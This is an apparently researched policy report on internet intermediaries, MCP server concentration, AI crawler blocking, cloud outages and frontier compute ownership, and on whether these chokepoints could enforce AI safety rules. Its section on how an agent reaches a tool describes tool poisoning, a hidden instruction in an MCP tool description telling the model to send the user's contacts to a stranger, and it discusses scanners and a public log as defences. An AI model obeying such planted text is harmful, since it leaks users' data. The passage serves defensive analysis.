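In *Censorship by Proxy* (2006), Kreimer argued that governments gain most by pressing the weakest link between speaker and audience. An internet company may have little at stake in any one user's speech, so it will often give way where the speaker would have fought. Balkin, in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), uses the term collateral censorship for cases where a state threatens one party with liability for another's speech and the threatened party protects itself by removing too much.

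Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) documents informal agreements in which companies such as Google, PayPal and GoDaddy acted against sellers of counterfeit goods. Under pressure from governments and brand owners, the companies often did more than the law required. Such agreements are quick to arrange and can work across borders, but they leave the people affected with little to challenge in court.

Farrell and Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that where many of a network's connections run through a few hubs, a state with legal authority over a hub can gather information from it (the "panopticon effect") or deny adversaries access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States obtained data from it to trace terrorist funding, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to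 disconnect Iranian banks.

These two effects correspond roughly to visibility and the ability to act, and a state may have one without the other. The Spanish court could not easily sort the traffic inside Cloudflare's network, but it could order Spanish companies to block access to it. The theory is better at explaining why a state would want to control a hub than whether that control will work. Banks could not easily replace SWIFT, for example, but Kiwi Farms kept finding new suppliers.

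### Liability, clear duties and appeals

The main reason to expect over-removal is the host's incentives. Suppose a host earns $240 a year from a website and would have to pay $100,000 if a court found the site's content illegal. Dropping the site is cheaper whenever the chance of that penalty exceeds 0.24% (240 divided by 100,000). A host that is almost certain the site is lawful may still decide to drop it, because the site's owner and readers are the ones harmed by a mistaken removal.

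Some evidence suggests that intermediaries receive many bad requests. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), examined a large sample of copyright requests, mostly to Google's search engine, and judged nearly 30% to be of questionable validity. That figure counts requests, not wrongful removals, but companies that process millions of requests by software will struggle to catch the errors.

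Cloudflare's conduct doesn't fit the simple version of the theory. American law gave it broad protection from liability for its customers' content, and it kept serving the three sites for years. But it has also fought AGCOM in court under threat of a large fine. Liability probably causes more over-removal when the company is small and can't afford years of litigation, and when the customer pays little or nothing.

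Defenders of intermediary duties reply that good rules can limit the problem. The EU's Digital Services Act makes a host liable only if it knows about illegal content and fails to act promptly. It also bars governments from requiring general monitoring. A host that removes material must normally tell the customer why, and online platforms, except small ones, must also offer a way to appeal. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Repeating Failure*, published by a technology trade association, argues that Spain should use these procedures instead of address blocking.

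These protections weaken further down the network. A social media company must give its users both reasons and an appeal, a cloud host generally has to give only reasons, and a service that just carries or temporarily stores data doesn't have to give either. Yet a decision lower down can remove far more at once. Prince argued in 2017 that due process mattered more in such cases than free speech, because companies like Cloudflare lack the political legitimacy of courts and legislators.

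An appeal also helps only someone who knows about the block and can challenge it in time. Prado found that many Italian site owners learned of a block only when customers complained or emails failed to arrive. A Spanish block may end when the match does, before the owner could have contacted a lawyer. Cloudflare has complained to the US government that the affected sites have no judicial remedy in Spain, according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*. Prado and colleagues want AGCOM to publish each block immediately and have a team ready to correct mistakes. They also want it to stop blocking addresses, since faster appeals would not make blocking a shared address more accurate.

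### How much removal reduces reach

A site that comes back can still lose many of its visitors, because some people won't follow it to a new address. Kiwi Farms lost casual users far faster than committed ones. Losing casual users would do more to limit the spread of propaganda than to stop a small group planning an attack.

Research on piracy shows that substitution also depends on how many alternatives remain. When British internet providers blocked the Pirate Bay, users mostly turned to other pirate sites, proxies or virtual private networks (VPNs). When the providers later blocked many sites, each extra block made the next alternative harder to find. Total visits to pirate sites fell and visits to legal services such as Netflix rose, according to the studies that TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* summarises.

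Counting only visits to a removed site can overstate the effect of removing it. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used panels of American internet users to track where Parler's users went during the five weeks it was offline after Amazon disabled its service. Those users became more likely to use similar networks such as Gab and Rumble, and their total activity on fringe social media did not fall.

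The most effective withdrawals came when several suppliers acted together or when a supplier's own supplier refused service, as Voxility did with Epik. But a provider can be reluctant to act when the customer has few alternatives. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek certificate authority, gave Kiwi Farms three days' notice that it would revoke the certificates for its dark-web addresses. Vu and colleagues report that Harica postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other authority issued such certificates. Harica chose to wait for the police to investigate.

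An AI developer serving millions of people needs far more hardware than a forum does, so fewer other providers could host it. A cloud provider's threat to withdraw service would therefore be more powerful than Cloudflare's, but a mistaken suspension would also do more damage, and a careful provider would be more hesitant to act without a legal order.

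## Front-end services in AI traffic: agent tools, crawlers and outages

Cloudflare handles the traffic to the websites where people use ChatGPT and Claude, and much of the traffic between AI agents and the outside tools they use. On millions of other sites, it can also block the crawlers that collect text for AI companies.

### How an agent reaches a tool

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching a database or booking a meeting. The model only produces text, so other software has to carry them out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic developed and later gave to a Linux Foundation body, is a common format for connecting models to that software.

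Suppose someone asks an agent to find a free hour in a colleague's calendar.

1. The agent's software connects to the calendar company's MCP server, and they agree on a version of the protocol.
2. The software asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The software adds this list to the text that the model reads.
4. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, the software sends it to the server, and the result comes back to the model.

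MCP servers originally ran on the user's own computer. Many now run remotely and take requests over the web, so a front-end service can sit in front of them as it does for an online shop.

The third step creates a risk known as tool poisoning. A dishonest operator could hide a sentence in the calendar tool's description telling the model to send the user's contacts to a stranger. The model might follow this instruction because it receives the description alongside the user's instructions. Companies that connect agents to tools therefore want to inspect the descriptions before the model receives them.

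### Cloudflare's share of MCP servers

For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 remote MCP servers and reached 76. Of these, 65 (85.5%) were on Cloudflare's network, which gives an HHI of 0.736.

The result depends heavily on where the servers came from. Sohail took all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that lists and hosts MCP servers. The Smithery servers were the 50 most used, 50 from further down the ranking and 50 that few people used. The 56 Smithery servers that responded were all at the company's own domain. If all 56 were behind Cloudflare, as seems likely, only 9 of the other 20 servers were.

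| | Smithery | Official registry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers tried | 150 | 29 | 179 |
| Servers reached | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Behind Cloudflare | 56 (assumed) | 9 (implied) | 65 |
| Required a login | 53 | 10 | 63 |
| Listed their tools without a login | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Connection failed | 3 | 3 | 6 |

On that assumption, the HHI for the 20 official servers alone is about 0.275. Sohail's threshold for high concentration, 0.25, comes from the 2010 US merger guidelines. Both HHI figures also exceed the 0.18 threshold in the 2023 guidelines. But 20 servers is a very small sample, and if two of the nine on Cloudflare had each used a separate small host, the index would have been 0.20.

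Cloudflare's hold on these servers is also weaker than its share suggests, because 56 of the 65 probably came through a single customer, Smithery. If Smithery changed its front-end service, Cloudflare's count would fall to nine. Smithery has more direct control over tool publishers, since each would have to move their own server to leave.

Sohail dates the measurements to June 2025, and MCP has changed quickly since then. The study counts servers, not the calls that agents make to them, and it leaves out the private servers that companies run for their own staff.

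### A login that keeps inspectors out

Smithery required a login for 94.6% of the servers Sohail tried there, while 50% of the servers tried elsewhere required one. Excluding failed connections, the figures are 53 out of 53 and 10 out of 17.

The comparison can't show that Smithery caused the difference, because more careful operators may have chosen Smithery. The platform's design is better evidence. Smithery puts all its hosted servers behind one gateway, which requires a valid access token before an MCP session can start, so even an operator who had never thought about security would get the login. Squarespace's customers got TLS 1.3 in the same way, but the login also blocks users without a valid token.

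The login requirement also limited how many servers Sohail could scan for safety. Sohail used AgentSeal, a scanner that compares a server's tool descriptions with known ways of manipulating a model. Those descriptions can't be read without logging in if the server requires it, so AgentSeal could examine only seven of the 76 servers. It rated all seven safe. Sohail had hoped to train a program to predict AgentSeal's verdict from public information, but couldn't because the verdicts were all the same.

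Seven clean results are weak evidence about other MCP servers. If a third of all MCP servers had poisoned descriptions, a random sample of seven would still include none of them about 6% of the time. These seven also weren't a random sample.

Sohail calls this a trade-off between security and observability, though the login only stops inspectors who have no account. A company could register and then scan the tools it planned to use, and Smithery could presumably scan everything that passes through its gateway. So only the platform and its users can now check the tools, and outsiders have to trust what the platform reports.

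As one remedy, Sohail suggests a public log of tool descriptions, modelled on the certificate logs that browser makers use. An operator would submit each version of a description to the log, and an agent's software would check that the server's current description matched the logged one. This would expose a poisoned description even on a server with a login. It wouldn't reveal what the tool's code did with a user's data after the agent called the tool.

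### Blocking AI crawlers

AI companies use programs called crawlers to download web pages, to train models or to answer a user's question with current information. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. The crawlers' operators can ignore that request, but a front-end service can refuse to deliver pages to them.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on domains newly added to its network, though their owners could choose to let the crawlers in. Existing customers could switch on a similar block. The same day, according to PPC Land, Cloudflare launched a scheme that lets site owners charge crawlers for access.

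The site owner can accept this ordinary default, like TLS 1.3, without doing anything, but it denies service to the crawler's operator. Cloudflare can usually do this without losing a customer, because its customer is the site owner, not the crawler's operator. Refusing OpenAI is more awkward because it runs one of the busiest AI crawlers and also pays for Cloudflare's services.

By August 2024, more than 35% of the 1,000 most popular websites were already blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, without a default. The default probably matters more for small sites whose owners had never considered whether to block crawlers.

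Cloudflare has to recognise a crawler to apply the block. Most well-known crawlers send a name with each request, such as GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Anyone can omit or fake the name, so Cloudflare also runs a machine-learning model that scores every request for signs of automation. Customers use these scores to decide which bots to admit (Cloudflare, 2025). In October 2025 the company proposed a registry format for bot authentication, which would help crawlers prove who operates them, although dishonest operators could decline to take part.

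The best-known dispute began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of using disguised crawlers on sites that had blocked the ones it openly identified. Cloudflare had set up new domains that barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity about those domains and received detailed answers. Perplexity replied that it had fetched pages to answer users' questions, which it did not consider crawling, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

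The two companies disagreed partly about a definition. In its own statistics, Cloudflare separates crawling for training, crawling for search and visits an AI system makes on a user's instructions. A website receives much the same request in each case, and only the AI company knows for certain how the page is used afterwards.

Googlebot, the largest crawler, mostly escapes rules against AI crawlers because few site owners can risk blocking it. In 2025 it made 4.5% of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, compared with 4.2% for AI crawlers. Cloudflare kept Googlebot out of the AI category because Google uses it both for its search engine and to train AI. A site owner who blocked it to stay out of the training data would risk disappearing from Google, which supplied 89.5% of search traffic in the same figures.

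The 4.2% figure covers all of 2025, half a year before the new default and half a year after it, so it doesn't measure the default's effect. Site owners have a reason to keep using the default, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity each crawled at least ten pages for every visitor they sent back. Owners and Cloudflare therefore share a commercial interest in enforcement, but they would not automatically have one in enforcing a safety rule for AI models.

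### What stopped during the outages

Outages are a rough test of how much AI services depend on their suppliers. Early news reports tend to list every service that users complained about, so the companies' own incident reports are better evidence.

Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 began at 06:48 UTC in its Northern Virginia data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that updates the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Two copies of this software were running at once. The slower copy overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one, and the faster copy then deleted the old list as out of date. That left DynamoDB with no address, so neither customers nor Amazon's other services could connect to it. Amazon restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines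 for most of the day.

Perplexity noticed a problem six minutes after the failure began. Its website and API were down for about three hours, which it blamed on AWS, according to Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that OpenAI had also acknowledged disruption. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, so a model loaded onto rented machines before the failure could in principle have kept answering. But an AI service also needs databases, logins and network addresses, which can fail while the machines running the model are fine.

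Claude's website also went down that day, for eight minutes, while Amazon was still recovering. IsDown's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that the cause was a faulty software deployment, which the company reversed, so timing alone would have been a misleading guide to the cause.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 started in the system that scores bots. A change to database permissions more than doubled the number of entries in a file that Cloudflare sends to its whole network every few minutes. The software reading the file had a limit of 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. Visitors to many customers' sites saw error pages from 11:20 UTC until about 14:30.

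Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's service kept working during the outage covered in SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). OpenAI (2025) reports errors on its websites, including ChatGPT's, while its mobile apps and API were unaffected. Anthropic listed only the claude.ai website as affected and blamed an outside vendor, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025). Neither company named Cloudflare, although the times of their incidents closely match the Cloudflare outage.

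The API kept working even though OpenAI lists Cloudflare among the companies that handle its customers' data. Either the API used another route, or it passed through Cloudflare without using the bot scores. The second explanation is plausible because almost all API traffic comes from software, so a test for automation would be of little use.

Cloudflare failed again on 5 December 2025, for about 25 minutes. Anthropic's *Claude.ai is unavailable* (2025) again lists only the website as affected and attributes the fix to an upstream provider.

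The failures of 3 September 2026 looked different. Anthropic reported errors across several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC, and the chatbot Grok went down at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT followed at 14:43. This time Claude's API and its coding tool failed too. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners".

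Anthropic may have been one of those partners. ITPro notes that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, though it also uses several other suppliers. OpenAI attributed its trouble to a routing error. Some people suggested that Claude and Grok users had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but none of the companies confirmed a common cause.

| Date | Reported cause | AI services that failed | Reported as unaffected |
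|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | Power failure at a cloud data centre | ChatGPT, Sora and many of OpenAI's APIs | OpenAI's text completions API |
| 3 October 2025 | Error at an unnamed upstream provider | Claude's website, API, developer console and coding tool | None named |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's address software | Perplexity's website and API; ChatGPT, according to press reports | Amazon virtual machines already running |
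| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's bot-scoring file | Websites of ChatGPT, Sora and Claude | OpenAI's mobile apps and API |
| 5 December 2025 | Upstream provider, during a Cloudflare outage | Claude's website | None named |
| 3 September 2026 | Memphis computing centre (Grok); routing error (ChatGPT); no shared cause established | Grok, several Claude models, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool | Grok's European API |

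When Cloudflare failed, people could not reach the AI websites, but businesses could still use at least OpenAI's models through the API. Failures in the systems behind the front end were more likely to take down websites and APIs together. If a front-end service withdrew from an AI developer, the disruption would therefore be immediate and very public, but it might not affect the developer's business customers.

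The December 2024 failure in the table shows why having a copy elsewhere is not always enough to prevent a long outage. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) says the company's databases had copies around the world, but switching a whole region over to them required manual work by the cloud provider. ChatGPT took more than seven hours to recover fully.

Accidental outages only partly show what would happen if a provider deliberately suspended a developer. The developer gets no warning of an accident, and if it expects a repair within hours, it has little reason to move. With a month's notice, it could arrange another front-end service, as Kiwi Farms did with almost none. But a short outage tests only a service's emergency arrangements. After a permanent withdrawal, the developer would have to find lasting replacements for everything the provider supplied.

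The November outage also shows how a provider can enforce a rule by mistake. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no crash, but every request got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots began turning away human visitors. Cloudflare's login service also failed, and most people who tried to sign in to an application through it could not.

Cloudflare says it now rolls out most internal configuration changes gradually, instead of to its whole network at once. Even so, another faulty change in February 2026 cut some customers off from the internet (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). A provider that introduced safety rules gradually would also be slower to respond to an emergency.

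### Rules a front-end service could apply to AI

A front-end service could require people to log in before they use an AI website, or require an agent to present a token before it uses a tool. It could refuse crawlers and agents that don't prove who operates them. It could also stop serving an AI site, such as one that sells fake nude images of real people. It already has the technology to do all of this, and doesn't need to know how the AI works.

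Rules about the model itself are much harder to enforce. If a shop has a chatbot on its website, Cloudflare could read the visitor's question and the chatbot's answer and block certain words. But the shop's server contacts the model over a separate connection, and Cloudflare can't reliably identify the model from what it sees. If the shop replaced Claude with an open-weight model on its own hardware, Cloudflare might see only a change in the style of the answers.

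Cloudflare at least knows that OpenAI operates the ChatGPT site. But it is no better able than a company that rents out chips to confirm that OpenAI ran a particular safety test, and it can't tell whether the model that answered is the one OpenAI tested.

Cloudflare does know more when it sells its own AI services. Its AI Gateway passes customers' requests to models they select by name. In November 2026 the gateway had trouble with four versions of Google's Gemini 4, for which Cloudflare also handled the billing, according to outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026). Workers AI runs openly available models on Cloudflare's own machines, so the company's position there is roughly that of AWS with Bedrock. Cloudflare could refuse requests for a particular model on either service. But a customer who lost access to a Gemini model on the gateway could open an account with Google and send requests there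 directly.

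## Who owns and runs the machines behind frontier models

A front-end service can block access to an AI website, but the model runs on chips in a data centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the chips they use. A cloud provider could enforce a safety rule as the owner or operator of those chips. Its power would depend on how much frontier AI work its machines do and on whether the developer could manage without them.

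### Five companies with most of the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers.

Google owned the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly 25% of the world total. TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself, made up almost 4 million of that. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips and any they rented abroad.

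Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number. A seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training. Inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory, which this unit does not measure.

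No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who bought them. It starts from chipmakers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company filings, analysts' estimates and the buyers' spending on equipment. For 2025, it attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. Google and Amazon also have many chips they designed themselves.

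This method reliably identifies the big owners, but their exact shares are less certain. A newsletter version of the same finding by Epoch AI gave the five companies about two thirds of the total, up from about 60%. The figures also count chips when the maker records the sale, although a data centre may take weeks or months to install them.

The totals are also going out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

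The end-2025 shares give a fairly low score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Google had 25%, and the other four companies had 46% between them. If they had equal shares, each owned 11.5%:

HHI = 0.25² + 4 × 0.115² = 0.0625 + 0.0529 ≈ 0.115

An equal split gives the lowest possible index, but Microsoft probably owned much more than Oracle. If Microsoft had 16%, Meta and Amazon 11.5% each and Oracle 7%, the index would rise only to 0.119. The remaining 29% of chips belonged to Chinese companies, smaller clouds, research laboratories and others. Even if each of these owners had 5%, together they would add less than 0.015 to the index.

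The whole market therefore scores between about 0.12 and 0.13, slightly below web hosting in the United States (0.136) and well below the 0.18 threshold for a highly concentrated market. A few large companies own a disproportionate share of the chips, but none dominates the way Cloudflare dominates web hosting in Thailand.

### Chips owned, chips used, inference and requests

A company's share of the world's chips can differ greatly from its share of frontier AI. Meta owned more than a tenth of the chips but used perhaps half of them to recommend posts and adverts, and it had no cloud business to rent out the rest. An ideal measure of a host's coverage would count the requests to frontier models that its machines answer, but the published figures are not nearly that detailed.

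| What is counted | Best available figure | Where it comes from | Known for each host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips owned | About 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | Chipmakers' sales and buyers' accounts | Yes, for the largest owners |
| Chips used by five leading developers | About 6.1 million at the end of 2025 | Models based on power, spending and ownership | Only in part |
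| Chips used for inference | About half of OpenAI's in 2025 | Reported spending | No |
| Requests served | None by host | Companies' private records | No |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, so the second row is based on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

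The estimate for OpenAI has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time and works out how many of them would draw that much power. This gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million.

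For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google DeepMind's capacity was even harder to estimate, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI took Google's 4.98 million H100 equivalents, assumed that 69% were running, and attributed 46% of those to DeepMind, or about 1.58 million. The 46% involves a lot of guesswork, so the estimate has a 90% interval of 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

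Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's operational AI computing power at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The range depends largely on how long chips take to install. If installation takes three months, chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running, and OpenAI's 1.74 million made up 11%. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was nearly 15%.

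The September estimates for all five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the higher total and 51% of the lower one. So the biggest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips. Much of the rest went to other developers, open-weight models, image generators and recommendation systems.

Much less data is available on inference. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. These are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of computing power because chips of equal power vary in price. Anthropic's figure for serving customers presumably also leaves out answers that Claude gives to the company's own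 researchers, which would count as research.

Neither company has published how it divides its inference among its hosts, and the hosts disclose just as little. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from hyperscale cloud companies. None could or would say how many chips the clouds had in each region, which the companies treat as highly confidential.

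Even a full count of inference chips wouldn't show how many requests each host served. Suppose two hosts each devote 1,000 chips to inference. Each chip on the first host runs a small model and answers 100 short questions a minute, while each chip on the second runs a large model and completes 10 longer tasks a minute. The first host has half the chips but serves 91% of the requests. A rule against dangerous uses might matter far more on the second host, so a request count would also have to distinguish between models.

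Researchers could count both domains and connections for TLS, and the two counts ranked Cloudflare and Amazon in opposite order. Outsiders have only something like the domain count for AI, because they can estimate who owns the chips but cannot monitor inference inside a company's data centres.

The 71% figure therefore does not measure the hyperscalers' share of frontier inference. Their actual share could be higher, because OpenAI and Anthropic have rented mostly from them. It could also be falling, because both developers have been adding other suppliers.

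### Three ways of hosting a model

A developer can run its model on rented machines, let a cloud provider sell access to the model, or buy its own machines. Most large developers do at least two of these.

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their computing capacity, and Epoch AI says that cloud partners own virtually all of it. For example, Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to some 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user. The developer decides how to use the rented chips and can switch them from answering customers to training a new model.

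The developer gives up some of that freedom when a cloud provider sells the model through its own service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's cloud platform. Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to switch the chips running the model there to research. Anthropic records all the revenue from Claude on these services, pays for the computing power and gives the cloud provider a share. Microsoft, by contrast, used to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue from the OpenAI models it hosted, but has paid no share since a renegotiation in April 2026.

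Cloud providers have the most control over individual users when they sell access to models through services such as Bedrock, but these services account for a minority of developers' computing. Epoch AI estimates that sales of Claude through the clouds brought in roughly $1 billion in 2025, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from inference. Serving those customers took only about 10% of Anthropic's computing power, and most of the rest went to research and training. Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models may have used up to about a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own rented fleet. Even a rule that worked perfectly on these services would miss most of what both developers do.

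Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (called xAI before SpaceX acquired it) mainly use machines that belong to their parent companies. No separate host can refuse them service on those machines, so requiring cloud providers to check their customers would do little unless the requirement also covered a company's own AI laboratory.

Even these companies rent some capacity. Epoch AI lists contracts that Meta signed in 2025 with CoreWeave for $14.2 billion, with Google for $10 billion and with Nebius for $3 billion, plus a reported $20 billion deal with Oracle. SpaceX now rents machines to Google as well as to Anthropic.

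Ownership can also be split among several companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such project. Anthropic is leasing more than a gigawatt of TPU systems from a company set up only to buy them, using $34.5 billion borrowed from investors. The systems will go into data centres that Anthropic rents from Fluidstack, a cloud company. Fluidstack rents the buildings from project companies led by developers such as TeraWulf and Cipher. Broadcom will cover part of the investors' losses if Anthropic stops paying for the chips, and Google will do the same if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

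A regulator would have to decide which of these companies is the host and should carry out the checks. The equipment company owns the chips but exists mainly to collect lease payments and repay its lenders. TeraWulf controls a building and its power supply. Fluidstack is probably the closest to a cloud provider, because it also sells deployment and operating services to Anthropic. Any of them might be able to interrupt the work, but none has the relationship with Anthropic that Amazon has at Project Rainier.

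### Developers and their hosts in late 2026

The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 with the hosts and contracts that companies, filings and news reports had disclosed by late 2026. Some of the contracted capacity was not yet running.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Own or parent company's machines | Outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Very few | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon, Cerebras |
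| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Most | SpaceX rents capacity to Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Very few | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Volta, Nscale, Lambda, Fluidstack |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Most | CoreWeave, Google, Oracle, Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Most | Oracle, at least until 2024 |

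Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it exchanged that position for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025. Microsoft is also no longer the only cloud company that sells OpenAI's models, which are now on Amazon Bedrock too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's total commitments for computing power at $750 billion in September.

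CoreWeave is the largest of the specialist AI clouds, which rent out little besides AI chips. Epoch AI puts its active data-centre capacity at 850 megawatts, probably enough to make it a larger owner than xAI at the end of 2025. Two customers supplied 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from such companies to its own customers, so a company using a model on Azure could be relying on a CoreWeave machine without having a contract with CoreWeave.

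Anthropic's supply of computing capacity is the best documented, because the company published its contracts when it filed to go public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes its three largest cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though payments fall due only as they deliver it. The table also includes figures for SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda from *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"* (정, 2026), for Volta from *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026), and for CoreWeave from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

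| Supplier to Anthropic | Value of contracts | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion | Five-year equipment leases, with up to $150 billion more from 2028 |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owed regardless of use |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029; from 2027 either side can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Owed regardless of use |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Not reported |
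| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Owed regardless of use |
| Volta | $10 billion | Six years |
| CoreWeave | $6.8 billion (reported) | Multi-year |

These sums can't be read as shares of Anthropic's computing power, because the contracts run for different periods and buy different things. Reported totals also differ. 정 gives more than $800 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, probably because the two totals cover different contracts. The table does show that Anthropic has at least four suppliers with contracts worth over $100 billion each.

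SpaceX's position has changed the most. Early in 2026 xAI mostly used its Memphis data centres for itself. It then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a price of $1.25 billion a month, and 정 reports that the rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the contracted sites are running. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Musk* that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed on 22 November that Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts. That would be about seven times Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

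Anthropic is also planning a network of data centres for its own use, called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the equipment, with $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The plan would make Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but other companies would still own much of the hardware and run the buildings.

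### Hosts that are also investors and competitors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic. Amazon put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that are converting into non-voting shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists another $5 billion from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets milestones. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

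Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic give it a reason to keep Anthropic in business, but no formal say in how Anthropic tests its models. If Amazon suspended Anthropic over a safety breach, it could lose a very large customer and reduce the value of its investment. Because of its guarantees, Google might also have to cover some of Fluidstack's rent if Anthropic's payments stopped. CoreWeave would risk about a fifth of its revenue by suspending OpenAI.

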